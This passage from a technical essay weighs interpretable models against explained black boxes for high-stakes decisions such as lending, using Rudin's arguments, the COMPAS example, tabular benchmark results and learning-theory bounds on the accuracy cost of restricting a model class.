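The third step follows only if an explanation has to imitate the whole model. A small tree that matched an ensemble for every possible applicant would make the ensemble redundant, so an explanation worth having separately must leave something out. But it need not be wrong, because many explanations are meant to describe only part of a model's behavior. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed $1,000 less. Anyone who can run the model can check this, and it may be entirely true, but nobody could use it in place of the model. The same is true of the finding that shuffling the external risk estimate lowers an ensemble's AUC.

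Rudin also objects that partial explanations can leave out too much. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. In one of Rudin's examples, the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", so neither shows why the network preferred one label. Other explanations give the smallest change in the data that would reverse a lender's decision. That change may not be the easiest one for a particular applicant to make, and the lender's records may not show which one is.

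The fourth step is also weaker than it looks. Rudin reasons that if a surrogate agrees with a black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are incorrect and nobody can trust any of them. But a lender that has both the surrogate and the black box can compare their outputs for each applicant and withhold the explanation when they disagree.

That check would not catch a surrogate that computes the same output differently. In the criminal records that Rudin has worked with, age and criminal history are correlated with race. A surrogate could therefore use race to imitate a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history alone. Its predictions might match the model's almost perfectly, but its explanation would still be false. This objection is stronger than the one about imperfect agreement, because improving the agreement does not answer it.

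### Using both

In *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Leblanc (2023) lists the faults of both approaches and argues that each makes up for the other's faults, so they are not substitutes.

Reading a model does not answer every question about it. Leblanc illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with nearly the same regression line but very different scatter plots. Someone who saw only the line could not tell which dataset it came from. A scorecard likewise does not show which past customers most influenced its points, or whether a harmless-looking feature carries information about applicants' sex or race. Analysis after training can help answer both questions.

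People can check an explanation against a readable model. On the seven-line FICO scorecard, the external risk estimate can change the total by four points and the revolving balance by only two. If an importance list ranked the balance first, a reader would have reason to question it. Leblanc also cites a study by Markus and colleagues in which different importance methods disagreed less as the number of features fell.

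Leblanc offers no experiments, and most of the argument is compatible with Rudin's conclusion. It supports applying explanation methods to interpretable models but gives a bank no reason to prefer a black box. Some of the tools that Leblanc credits to explainability, such as statistics on how a model treats different groups, require only the model's outputs, so an analyst could calculate them for any model.

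### COMPAS and a three-rule list

The best-known test of the claim about equal accuracy comes from American criminal justice. The secret COMPAS system, which informs decisions on bail and parole, takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin compares it with a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
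- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the two are equally accurate on the Broward County data, with similar rates of true and false positives and negatives.

The short list also makes clerical mistakes less likely. If staff enter each input wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 inputs will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three inputs.

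The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to explain COMPAS scores. It found that race helped to predict the scores even after accounting for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so a linear surrogate could wrongly attribute the effects of other features to race. Even if COMPAS does not use race to calculate its scores, average scores could still differ between racial groups, because age and criminal history do.

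COMPAS is an awkward example of a complex model, however. Experts designed it by hand, and according to Rudin its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that secrecy brought the courts no accuracy, but it is weak evidence about whether a more complex model would have been more accurate. Rudin also cites studies in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well, across many definitions of reoffending and types of crime. Those studies are more relevant to the claim, but they cover one field and predate today's strongest models.

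### Accuracy on tables of data

Rudin writes that, for tabular data with meaningful features, such as credit records, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex classifiers, such as boosted trees, and much simpler ones, such as logistic regression, after preprocessing. Testing this claim requires choosing an interpretable model to compare with the complex one.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared nine interpretable methods for regression, where the target is a number, across 137 datasets, and seven for classification into two categories across 79 datasets. The study's total of sixteen methods counts four twice because they appear in both groups.

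In regression, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) ranked first. It is a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, and it can include terms for pairs of features. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came close behind, and linear models were near the bottom. In classification, the EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did poorly, but the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them. Billa and colleagues could not predict from a classification dataset's characteristics which method would do best on it, so a lender has to try several.

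In the same comparison, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse tree produced much smaller trees than the standard method, with similar accuracy, but took about a hundred times as long to train. Billa and colleagues did not include any black boxes, so their results do not show what a lender would give up by choosing an interpretable model.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) provides that comparison. Its black boxes include tabular foundation models, which did not exist when Rudin wrote. These are neural networks trained in advance on a large number of tables, often artificial ones. The user supplies the labelled rows of a new table along with the cases to predict, and the network predicts them without further training. The results table gives average accuracy on four collections of classification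 datasets.

| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |
| EBM | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |

The EBM was within a percentage point of CatBoost on three collections and 2.0 points behind on TALENT. Logistic regression trailed CatBoost by 4.4 to 8.5 points. Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well for additive models against boosted trees, but not, on average, for logistic regression on the features as supplied. Even the EBM trailed the foundation model by 1.4 to 5.1 points.

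The gaps are wider in regression. On 119 TALENT datasets, Eisenberg and colleagues divided each model's typical error by the standard deviation of the target, so a model that always predicts the average would score about 1. TabICLv2 scored 0.479, CatBoost 0.537, the EBM 0.601 and ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights) 0.702. The EBM's error was about 12% larger than CatBoost's, and ridge regression's was about 31% larger.

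Eisenberg and colleagues limited the classification training samples to 1,600 rows and used fixed settings for the rival models. TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 datasets, allows larger samples and careful tuning. It rates models by Elo, in which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the ratings of 99 entries. In classification, the best EBM entry has 1,302 points and the best CatBoost entry has 1,400, which implies that the EBM would win about 36% of comparisons between them. In regression, it would win only about 11%. The best linear entry would win about 13% of comparisons with CatBoost in classification and almost none in regression.

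These ratings count wins and ignore margins, so a model that always lost narrowly would rate very badly. According to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a technical report on a foundation model, TabArena compares models on AUC when predicting two categories, a penalty on poor probabilities when predicting more than two, and squared-error loss when predicting numbers, rather than on accuracy. A gap of 98 Elo points therefore doesn't imply that a lender would misjudge many more applicants.

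The standard an interpretable model must match has also risen quickly. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, the foundation model TabPFNv2 rated below tuned boosted trees. In Cheng and colleagues' October 2026 list, the leading foundation models rate more than 500 points above tuned boosted trees in classification.

Most of these tests draw the training and test cases at random from the same pool, but a lender has to make predictions about next year's applicants. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced the BeyondArena benchmark partly for this reason. Some of its 142 datasets test models on later cases than those in training, and others on a new group, such as a hospital absent from the training data. In June 2026, foundation models did well on datasets of up to 100,000 rows, but boosted trees and conventional neural networks led on new groups and on larger datasets. By September, *TabPFN-3.5*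 (2026) reported a foundation model that had closed much of that gap. Linear models did somewhat better on BeyondArena than on TabArena, but still poorly. The ratings from Cheng and colleagues imply that the best linear entry would beat CatBoost in about 22% of classification contests.

Rudin also argues that people improve their data by reading their models, which none of the benchmarks tests. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid from repair tickets, inspection reports and cable records, some dating from the 1890s. With the data held fixed, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Much larger gains came from interpreting the results, correcting errors in the data and trying again, and the most accurate models at the end were sparse. A benchmark holds the data fixed, so it measures the gap before anyone has learned anything from the model. However, an analyst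 could also use an explained black box to find errors in the data.

The benchmarks also use a broad definition of "interpretable". An EBM with fifty curves is much harder to understand than a seven-line scorecard, and the results for EBMs do not show how accurate a scorecard would be. The next section explains how to calculate the accuracy lost by restricting the model further.

### Making tabular foundation models readable

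Two projects in 2026 tried to keep the accuracy of a foundation model while making its predictions easier to inspect. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last stage of the model TabICL with a weighted average. For two categories coded as 0 and 1, the prediction for a new case x is

ŷ(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ,

where yᵢ is the outcome of the i-th training case and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. In one version, the weights are proportional to exp(−γ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖²). Here h is the network's internal description of a case, and γ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. A loan officer could see which past customers the prediction came from and how much each one counted.

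On 55 datasets, this version averaged 82.9% accuracy, against 83.3% for the standard TabICL and 81.5% for CatBoost. But its weights were spread over the equivalent of about 29% of the training cases. At that rate, a prediction based on the 7,844 FICO training customers would draw on the equivalent of more than 2,200 people, too many for anyone to review. When Miftachov and colleagues used only the five nearest cases, accuracy fell to 81.3%, about the same as CatBoost's.

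Eisenberg and colleagues later tested the method on their own four collections, where it was 0.5 to 4.6 points less accurate than TabICLv2. Part of that difference may be because the method builds on the original TabICL, an older foundation model.

Their own method, TICL³, gives a weight to each feature instead of to each past case. It works in four steps:

1. The foundation model predicts the outcome of every training case, without seeing that case's own label.
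2. An algorithm fits one linear model to those predictions, for use with all cases.
3. For each new case, the algorithm finds the 400 training cases that the foundation model represents most similarly, and fits a second linear model to the errors that the first one makes on them.
4. The sum of the two linear models gives the prediction. Each feature's contribution is its combined coefficient multiplied by the difference between the case's value and the average value.

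TICL³ was 0.3 to 1.6 points less accurate than TabICLv2 and more accurate than the best tree-based method on all four collections. Its linear models are surrogates, since the algorithm fits them to a black box's outputs, but they also make the predictions, so Rudin's worry about a mismatch between explanation and prediction doesn't apply.

It still relies on a black box, however, because the foundation model selects the 400 similar cases and the contributions do not show why it selected them. A feature with a coefficient of zero may have affected the selection. A small change in an applicant's record can also bring in different neighbours and so change the explanation abruptly. On ten datasets, the shared linear model alone had an accuracy of 76.1%, compared with 89.9% after the local correction. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the correction, which changes with every case. A loan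 officer could check the arithmetic for one applicant but could not learn a single rule that covers all applicants.

### Images and language

Rudin's fifth step is hardest to defend for images, where she accepts that deep neural networks brought major gains in accuracy. She proposes using networks with some interpretability built in, such as those that compare images with stored examples. People can inspect the comparison, but how the network measures similarity between image parts remains hard to interpret, as with the weighted average over past customers.

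For open-ended language tasks, such as answering questions or summarising documents, nobody has built a model that is both readable from input to output and about as good as a large language model. An analyst could use a language model to turn documents into a few features for a scorecard. The scorecard would be readable, but it would not show how the features were calculated, just as the FICO card does not show how its external risk estimate was calculated.

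Where no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists, Rudin's argument does not settle whether an organisation should use an explained black box, use a less accurate interpretable model or leave the decision to people. Even an incomplete explanation can reveal a fault in a black box. Rudin describes a neural network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment and not the patient's condition. Rudin writes that even an explained black box would have exposed the problem. However, a reassuring explanation does not prove that a model has no other faults.

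### Making the choice

The stakes should be considered first because they determine how much further analysis the choice needs. If errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, as with online advertising, a black box that performs well in testing is usually good enough. A lender's errors can cause people to lose a home or leave them with debts they cannot pay, so the lender should go on to consider its data.

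If the data are images or free text, the lender may find no interpretable model that works well enough. Credit records are a table of mostly meaningful features, so the lender can expect several interpretable models to be competitive and should fit them alongside the best black box available to it.

The lender then has to measure the accuracy gap on its own data, preferably by training on earlier applicants and testing on later ones. Benchmark averages are a poor substitute. On the German Credit data, for example, the 200-tree ensemble had no advantage over logistic regression in testing. If there is a gap, the lender can try to reduce it by improving the features. Each percentage point that remains means 100 more wrong predictions per 10,000 applicants, and the lender has to weigh those against the benefits of a model that people can check. Rudin has suggested banning black boxes from certain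 high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The size of the gap also depends on who must read the model. A credit specialist with time to study plots could work with an EBM. If loan officers must calculate scores by hand, they can't use the EBM, and the lender has to measure the gap again with a short scorecard. Someone who reasons from precedents, as many doctors do, may prefer to see five similar past cases. If the lender keeps the black box and only has to give applicants reasons, it needs to test whether those reasons match what the model did.

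## Calculating what a restriction to interpretable models costs

A lender can measure an accuracy gap only after training both models. Statistical learning theory, which relates error on a sample to error on new data, explains where the gap comes from and when to expect one. Dziugaite and colleagues applied the theory to interpretability without defining the term. They start with the class H of all models an analyst would allow, and suppose that someone has judged each one interpretable or not. The interpretable models form a subset, H_I. Enforcing interpretability means choosing a model from H_I rather than from all of H.

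The subset H_I can follow almost any definition of interpretability. If H contains decision trees of every size, H_I might contain those with at most three levels. If H contains neural networks, H_I might contain only those without hidden layers, which are linear models. It could also contain the networks that a simple surrogate imitates well, although Rudin would call those black boxes. Dziugaite and colleagues judge interpretability by a model's written form, so a short formula may be in H_I while a long formula that makes the same predictions is not. Their approach leaves out degrees of interpretability, disagreements between readers, and explanations that are clear for some applicants but not for others.

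### Approximation error and estimation error

Suppose the analyst picks the model in H with the lowest training error. Call this model ĥ, and let h* be the model in H with the lowest risk. No one can identify h*, but it allows the risk of ĥ to be split in two:

R(ĥ) = R(h*) + [R(ĥ) − R(h*)].

R(h*) is the approximation error, the lowest risk any model in the class can reach. It depends on the class and the source of the data but not on the sample. The bracket is the estimation error, the extra risk from choosing a model using a finite sample.

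Restricting the class cannot lower the approximation error. Every model in H_I is also in H, so the best model in H is at least as good as the best in H_I. The approximation error stays the same if H_I contains a model as good as h*, and rises otherwise.

The estimation error often falls, because a smaller class offers fewer ways to fit noise. Adding and subtracting the training errors of both models shows why:

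R(ĥ) − R(h*) = [R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ)] + [R̂(ĥ) − R̂(h*)] + [R̂(h*) − R(h*)].

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because ĥ has the lowest training error in the class. Each of the other brackets is at most G(H), the largest gap between training error and risk for any model in H. The estimation error is therefore at most 2G(H). The largest gap within a subset cannot exceed the largest gap in the whole class, so the restriction can lower this bound but cannot raise it.

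The table works through an invented case, in which the simple class might be scorecards and the large class boosted ensembles.

| | Simple class | Large class |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Estimation error with little data | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| **Risk with little data** | **0.14** | **0.17** |
| Estimation error with much data | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| **Risk with much data** | **0.122** | **0.09** |

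The restriction adds 0.04 to the approximation error in both cases. With little data, it reduces the estimation error by 0.07, so the simple model makes three fewer mistakes per 100 applicants. With much data, it reduces the estimation error by only 0.008, so the simple model makes about three more. If the estimation errors were inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, the two models would make the same number of mistakes on average at about three times the smaller sample size.

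With real data, an analyst can use test error to estimate only the total. Training both models on larger and larger samples gives some indication of the parts. If the large class's advantage levels off as the sample grows, the remaining gap is probably approximation error.

A smaller class does not always have a smaller estimation error. Dziugaite and colleagues note that when a class contains a nearly perfect model, the gap between training error and risk can shrink in proportion to C/m instead of √(C/m), where C measures the flexibility of the class and m is the number of training cases (called n in earlier sections). With 10,000 cases, and leaving out constants, the rate is 0.01 for a flexible class with C = 100 that contains a nearly perfect model, and about 0.03 for a simple class with C = 10 that does not contain one. Restricting the choice to the simple class could then increase both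 kinds of error.

In *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues define interpretability and then calculate its price. They describe reading a model as a series of steps, such as adding one coefficient to a linear model or one split to a tree. In the simplest version, a model's complexity is the number of steps needed to build it, and the price of interpretability is a curve showing the lowest error achievable at each level of complexity.

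They also consider the order of the steps. In one example, they predict a child's age from height and weight, which are strongly correlated. The best linear model has a coefficient of 2.12 for height and −0.94 for weight, and a mean squared error of 0.25. A reader who starts with the height term has a partial model with an error of 1.13. Starting with the weight term gives an error of 4.74, which is worse than the error of 2.04 with neither feature, because heavier children tend to be older and the coefficient is negative.

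Bertsimas and colleagues typically compute the error from the data used to fit the model. Restricting the class of models can never reduce the lowest training error, because every model in the restricted class is also in the full class. A lender who drew the curve from training data could therefore see a loss of accuracy from using the simple model, even where that model predicted better for new applicants.

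### A bound for a finite class

To calculate the ceiling on estimation error, start with one model that someone fixed before seeing the sample. Its training error is an average of m independent results, each 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that such an average lies more than ε from its expected value:

P(|R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

A learning algorithm chooses among many models, so the analyst needs the gap to be small for all of them at once. The probability that at least one model in H has a gap above ε is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most 2|H|e^(−2mε²), where |H| is the number of models. Setting this equal to d, the failure probability that the analyst will allow, and solving for ε gives

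ε = √((ln|H| + ln(2/d)) / (2m)).

With probability at least 1 − d, every model in H, including whichever one the algorithm picks, has a risk within ε of its training error. The next table gives this generalisation bound for four classes, with m = 1,000 and d = 0.05.

| Class | Number of models | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One model fixed in advance | 1 | 0.04 |
| Scorecards using 5 of 20 yes-or-no features | 7.9 × 10¹⁰ | 0.12 |
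| Linear models with 21 eight-bit parameters | 2¹⁶⁸ | 0.25 |
| Networks with 10,000 eight-bit parameters | 2⁸⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 5.3 |

The number of scorecards is the product of three numbers. There are 15,504 ways to choose five features out of 20. Each chosen feature gets a nonzero whole number of points from −5 to 5, which allows ten values per feature and 100,000 combinations across the five. The total lies between −25 and 25, so there are 51 possible thresholds for predicting default.

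If the best of these cards had a training error of 0.15, the lender could be 95% confident that its risk was at most 0.27. The bound on the gap between risk and training error, 0.12 here, depends on the logarithm of the number of models, so allowing 79 billion cards instead of one only about triples it. With the 7,844 FICO training customers, the scorecard bound falls to about 0.04. The class of networks would need about 1.9 million cases to match the scorecards' 0.12.

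These bounds hold for every source of data, including the least favourable, so they usually overstate the error. For the scorecards, twice the gap is 0.24, but the estimation error in the invented example was 0.02 with little data. The bounds are more useful for comparing classes than for predicting how much accuracy a lender will lose.

Counting models does not work for a class with infinitely many, such as linear models whose weights can be any real number. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, replaces the count. It is the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For example, one class contains the rules that predict default whenever the external risk estimate is below some threshold. For one applicant, these rules can give either answer, depending on the threshold. For two applicants with estimates of 60 and 70,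 no threshold predicts default for the second but not the first. The VC dimension is therefore 1, even though there are infinitely many thresholds. For linear models with 20 features and a constant, it is 21.

Up to a constant factor, the largest gap in a class with VC dimension v is at most √((v + ln(1/d))/m). A subset cannot have a larger VC dimension than the class that contains it, so restricting the class never makes this bound worse. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that a guarantee of this kind, valid for any source of data, exists only if the VC dimension is finite. It also notes that the theory has no comparable formula for approximation error. Whether a simple class contains a good model depends on the subject, and the analyst has to judge that informally.

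### Why an empty bound is not evidence of failure

An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so an upper bound of 5.3 on the gap between two error rates gives no information. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. It doesn't show that a network with 10,000 parameters will generalise badly from 1,000 cases, because the true gap could be small or large.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues show why counting models fails for networks. They trained a network with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. It correctly classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images. When they trained the same network on randomly assigned labels, it again matched every training label but classified only 9.78% of the test images correctly, about what guessing would achieve.

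The class, the training method and the number of images were the same both times. Any bound that depends only on these must allow for the 90-point gap with random labels, so it cannot be close to the 14-point gap with correct labels. In the same experiments, a plainer network with slightly more parameters also fitted the correct training labels perfectly. It classified only 52.39% of the test images correctly, so neither the number of parameters nor the training accuracy showed which network was better.

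Bounds that do give information about large networks treat the models in a class unequally. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives each model a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to no more than 1. With probability at least 1 − d, every model then satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/d)) / (2m)).

Equal weights of 1/|H| give almost the same bound as before. If the analyst instead gives more weight to models that compress to smaller files, the bound for the trained model depends mainly on the size of its own compressed file and very little on the rest of the class. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites a bound of this type that guarantees, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

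For language models, the early results were barely informative. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) guaranteed an error of at most 96.17% in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), compared with 99.99% for random guessing. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues obtained tighter bounds for models with up to 12 billion parameters. They measured loss in nats, a logarithmic unit in which random guessing scores about 11. In a typical case, the bound added about 1.8 to a training loss of about 2. The bounds also became tighter as the models grew, although counting parameters would suggest the opposite. However, they apply only to new tokens that follow passages in the training text, not to entirely new documents.

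Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved guarantees much closer to measured performance. They further trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, on problems with checkable answers. The original model was fixed before this training, so only the compressed size of the change counts towards the bound. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. Each subject had more than 400,000 training problems, and the guarantee holds only for new problems from the same source as those.

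Such bounds usually apply to the compressed model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that a bound for a version of LLaMA 2 with two bits per parameter does not necessarily hold for the original. A small file also does not make a model interpretable. A person would learn little from reading the compressed change to Qwen's weights.

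Wilson concludes that analysts can allow very flexible models and add a preference for simple ones, so they do not need to restrict the class of models. In one experiment, Wilson fitted polynomials to datasets of different sizes and complexities. In every case, a 15th-order polynomial with heavier penalties on higher-order terms did at least as well as both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one.

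Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations that rely on the simplicity of individual models. A classical theorem links the simplicity of a class of models to good generalisation, but they argue that no such theorem exists for a single model. Wilson could reply that the weighted bound is tighter for a model with a small file. But that bound holds for any weights chosen in advance, including weights that favour large files. It also doesn't explain why training on real data tends to produce networks that compress well.

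Wilson's argument gives a lender less reason to expect simple models to perform best whenever data are scarce, because a large model with suitable preferences can also have a small estimation error. That may be why tabular foundation models, whose preferences are learned from other tables, did so well in comparisons with at most 1,600 training rows.

### Fixing the class before seeing the data

All of these bounds require the analyst to fix the class, or the weights, without looking at the training sample. Suppose an analyst makes a table of the 1,000 training cases with their correct labels and declares it the only model in the class. Its training error is zero, and the formula for a single model would put its risk at no more than 0.04. But for new applicants, its predictions could be no better than guesses. The formula fails because the analyst chose the model after seeing the labels.

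Applying the scorecard bound of 0.12 to the FICO scorecard would be a milder version of this mistake. The bound assumes that someone fixed the 20 yes-or-no features in advance, but the algorithm that built the FICO scorecard chose cut-offs such as 70 and 78 from the data. If the algorithm could choose among 100 preset cut-offs for each of the 23 FICO features, there would be 2,300 possible lines and about 2.7 × 10²¹ five-line cards, and the bound for 1,000 cases would rise to 0.16.

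An analyst who doesn't know how long the card should be can use structural risk minimisation, which Sterkenburg and colleagues describe. Before seeing the data, the analyst lists several classes, such as cards with one line, two lines and so on up to ten, and divides the allowed failure probability among them. The algorithm then picks the card with the lowest sum of training error and bound. With ten classes, the bound for the original five-feature cards rises only from 0.120 to 0.125.

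Human judgments can also make the class depend on the sample. If a credit specialist looks at the training results and rejects every card with an implausible sign, the set of acceptable cards depends on those results. The bound for all 79 billion cards still covers the specialist's choice, because it holds for every card at once. But the lender can't use the small number of acceptable cards to claim a tighter bound. Dziugaite and colleagues allow the judgment to depend on held-out data and leave dependence on the training sample as an open problem.

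The same condition applies to the language-model bounds. Zhu and colleagues assume that the original Qwen model was fixed before the sample was drawn. Their training problems come from public collections, so this assumption would fail if Qwen's developers had already trained on some of those problems.

Testing the finished model on held-out cases avoids most of these difficulties, because the size of the class then doesn't matter. With the 2,615 FICO test customers, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.03 for any single model.

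### When many good models make a simple one likely

A small gap between training error and risk is little use if every scorecard predicts badly. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives a reason to expect that some simple model will predict well. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this after *Rashomon*, a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of a crime. The Rashomon set contains the models in a class whose training error is within a chosen margin of the lowest. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class in this set.

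If good models make up a large share of a complex class, and simple models are spread throughout the class, then at least one simple model is probably good. Semenova and colleagues calculate the probability by treating the simple class as a random sample from the large one, and define a good model by its true risk instead of its training error. Suppose the large class has 100,000 models, of which 1% are good. A random sample of 526 will include at least one good model about 99.5% of the time. If only 0.1% are good, the sample needs 5,156 models for the same probability. By the same calculation, if the 79 billion scorecards were a random sample from some much larger class, they would be about as likely to include a good model even if only one model in 15 billion were good.

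But scorecards are not a random sample, because they all add up points and use a few features. If default depended on a complicated interaction among ten features, every scorecard might miss it, even if the large class contained many good models. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the random sample is artificial, and use it to imitate the way some simple classes are spread through more complex ones.

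Semenova and colleagues' more general theorem assumes that some simple model has a true risk within γ of the best in the large class. If so, restricting the lender to simple models adds at most γ to the approximation error, and the lender gets the tighter bound of the simple class. But the theorem then assumes most of what the lender wanted to find out, and they admit that no one can check the assumption, because it concerns true risk.

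They therefore prove another version about training error, which makes two different assumptions. The loss must change smoothly, so that similar models have similar errors, and every good complex model must have a simple model close to it. If both hold, a larger Rashomon set guarantees more good simple models. The second assumption can be very hard to meet with models that people can read. In one approximation result that Semenova and colleagues list, complex models are approximated by functions made of N constant pieces, like the leaves of a tree, and the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/k), where k is the number of features. With 20 features, halving the error could take about a million times as many pieces. Real data may need far fewer, but the theorem does not show that a tree with ten leaves will be close enough.

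Noise may explain why simple models often do well on lending and medical data. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios. Noise makes overfitting easier, so analysts choose a simpler class of models, and a larger share of the models in a simpler class tends to be close to the best. Repayment is noisy because two borrowers with identical records may have different luck with their health or their jobs. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives an exception, in which a complicated function determines every label without noise.

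*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states the conclusion more strongly. A large Rashomon effect and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity do not occur together if there is enough noise and the simple class can represent the complex one well enough. Much depends on how well the simple class can do this. Foundation models outperform additive models on many tables, which suggests that noise alone does not guarantee a simple model of equal accuracy.

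The argument is most useful for deciding whether to search for a simple model. Semenova and colleagues found that where the Rashomon set was large, different algorithms tended to perform similarly, and accurate simple models existed. A lender can quickly run several standard algorithms. If they all have about the same test error, a slower search for a good scorecard is more likely to succeed, although similar errors do not prove that a good scorecard exists.

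### The cost of finding the simple model

So far we have assumed that the analyst finds the model with the lowest training error in the class, but for some classes of readable models no fast method of doing so is known. Optimisation error is the training error of the model the algorithm found minus the lowest training error in the class.

Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate the problem with 3-term DNF formulas (DNF stands for disjunctive normal form). Each formula consists of three lists of yes-or-no conditions, and predicts "yes" if a case meets every condition on at least one list. A lender's formula might predict default if the applicant has

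(late payments AND a high balance) OR (a new account) OR (a recent inquiry).

With k features there are at most 3^(3k) such formulas, since each list can require a feature, require its absence or ignore it. For 20 features and 1,000 cases, the finite-class bound is 0.19, so learning the class takes only a moderate amount of data. But even if some formula of this form fits perfectly, no algorithm can always find a good one in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features, unless RP = NP. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe to be hard.

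The task becomes easy if the analyst allows a less readable form. The lender's formula is equivalent to

(late payments OR a new account OR a recent inquiry) AND (a high balance OR a new account OR a recent inquiry).

Any 3-term formula can be rewritten as a series of "or" statements that must all be true. Each statement takes one condition from each of the three terms. With 20 features there are 40 possible conditions, because each feature can be present or absent, so there are 40³ = 64,000 possible statements. An algorithm can start with all of them and cross out every statement that is false for some training case labelled "yes". If a 3-term formula fits the data perfectly, the remaining statements, taken together, will too.

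This method is fast, but the result may contain thousands of statements. It also needs more data, since the required sample grows with k³ instead of 3k. If a 3-term formula determines the labels, both classes have an approximation error of zero. The readable class then has the lower estimation error, and its only disadvantage is the longer computing time.

The hardness result concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. Still, a lender who gets a poor result from a quick search for a scorecard can't tell whether no good scorecard exists or the algorithm missed it. An exact search can settle this when the problem is small enough.

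### Extracting a small model from a large one

Another way to find a readable model is to train an ensemble first and keep only a few of its rules. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) presents an algorithm that selects the rules, shortens them and reweights them. In one test, the exact version of the search chose 20 rules from an ensemble of 100 trees in under two seconds, while a leading commercial solver had not found the best solution after three hours.

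They used the method to predict household income from an American survey with 4,000 respondents and 15,000 features. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in income that a model accounts for on new data. A boosted ensemble with 32,000 rules reached 0.55, ten extracted rules reached 0.50, and a single tree with four rules reached 0.28.

The set of candidate rules depends on the training sample, because the ensemble learned them from it. This breaks the condition that Dziugaite and colleagues rely on. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the comparison. Instead of a best model fixed in advance, they use the best combination of up to K rules that anyone could have chosen from that particular ensemble. With no penalty on the size of the weights, and leaving out a small term for the failure probability, their bound has the form

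error of the extracted model ≤ constant × [error of the best K-rule combination + σ²KD ln(emp)/m].

Error means the average squared distance from the true relationship, σ² is the variance of the noise, D is the depth of the deepest tree, p is the number of features and e is about 2.718. The first term in the brackets corresponds to approximation error and the second to estimation error. With ten rules from trees of depth six and the survey's 4,000 respondents, the estimation term is about 0.28σ². With all 32,000 rules it would be about 900σ², which is as uninformative as the bound for the 10,000-parameter network.

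The bound shows how the error grows with the number and depth of the rules, but Liu and colleagues do not give its constant, so a lender could not use it to guarantee an error rate. It also measures error at the feature values in the training sample, so it does not directly cover new applicants with different records. The bound applies only when the search is exact or nearly exact. Across 25 datasets, ten extracted rules had a median R² about 10% below the full ensemble's, but those results came from a faster approximate algorithm to which the bound does not apply.

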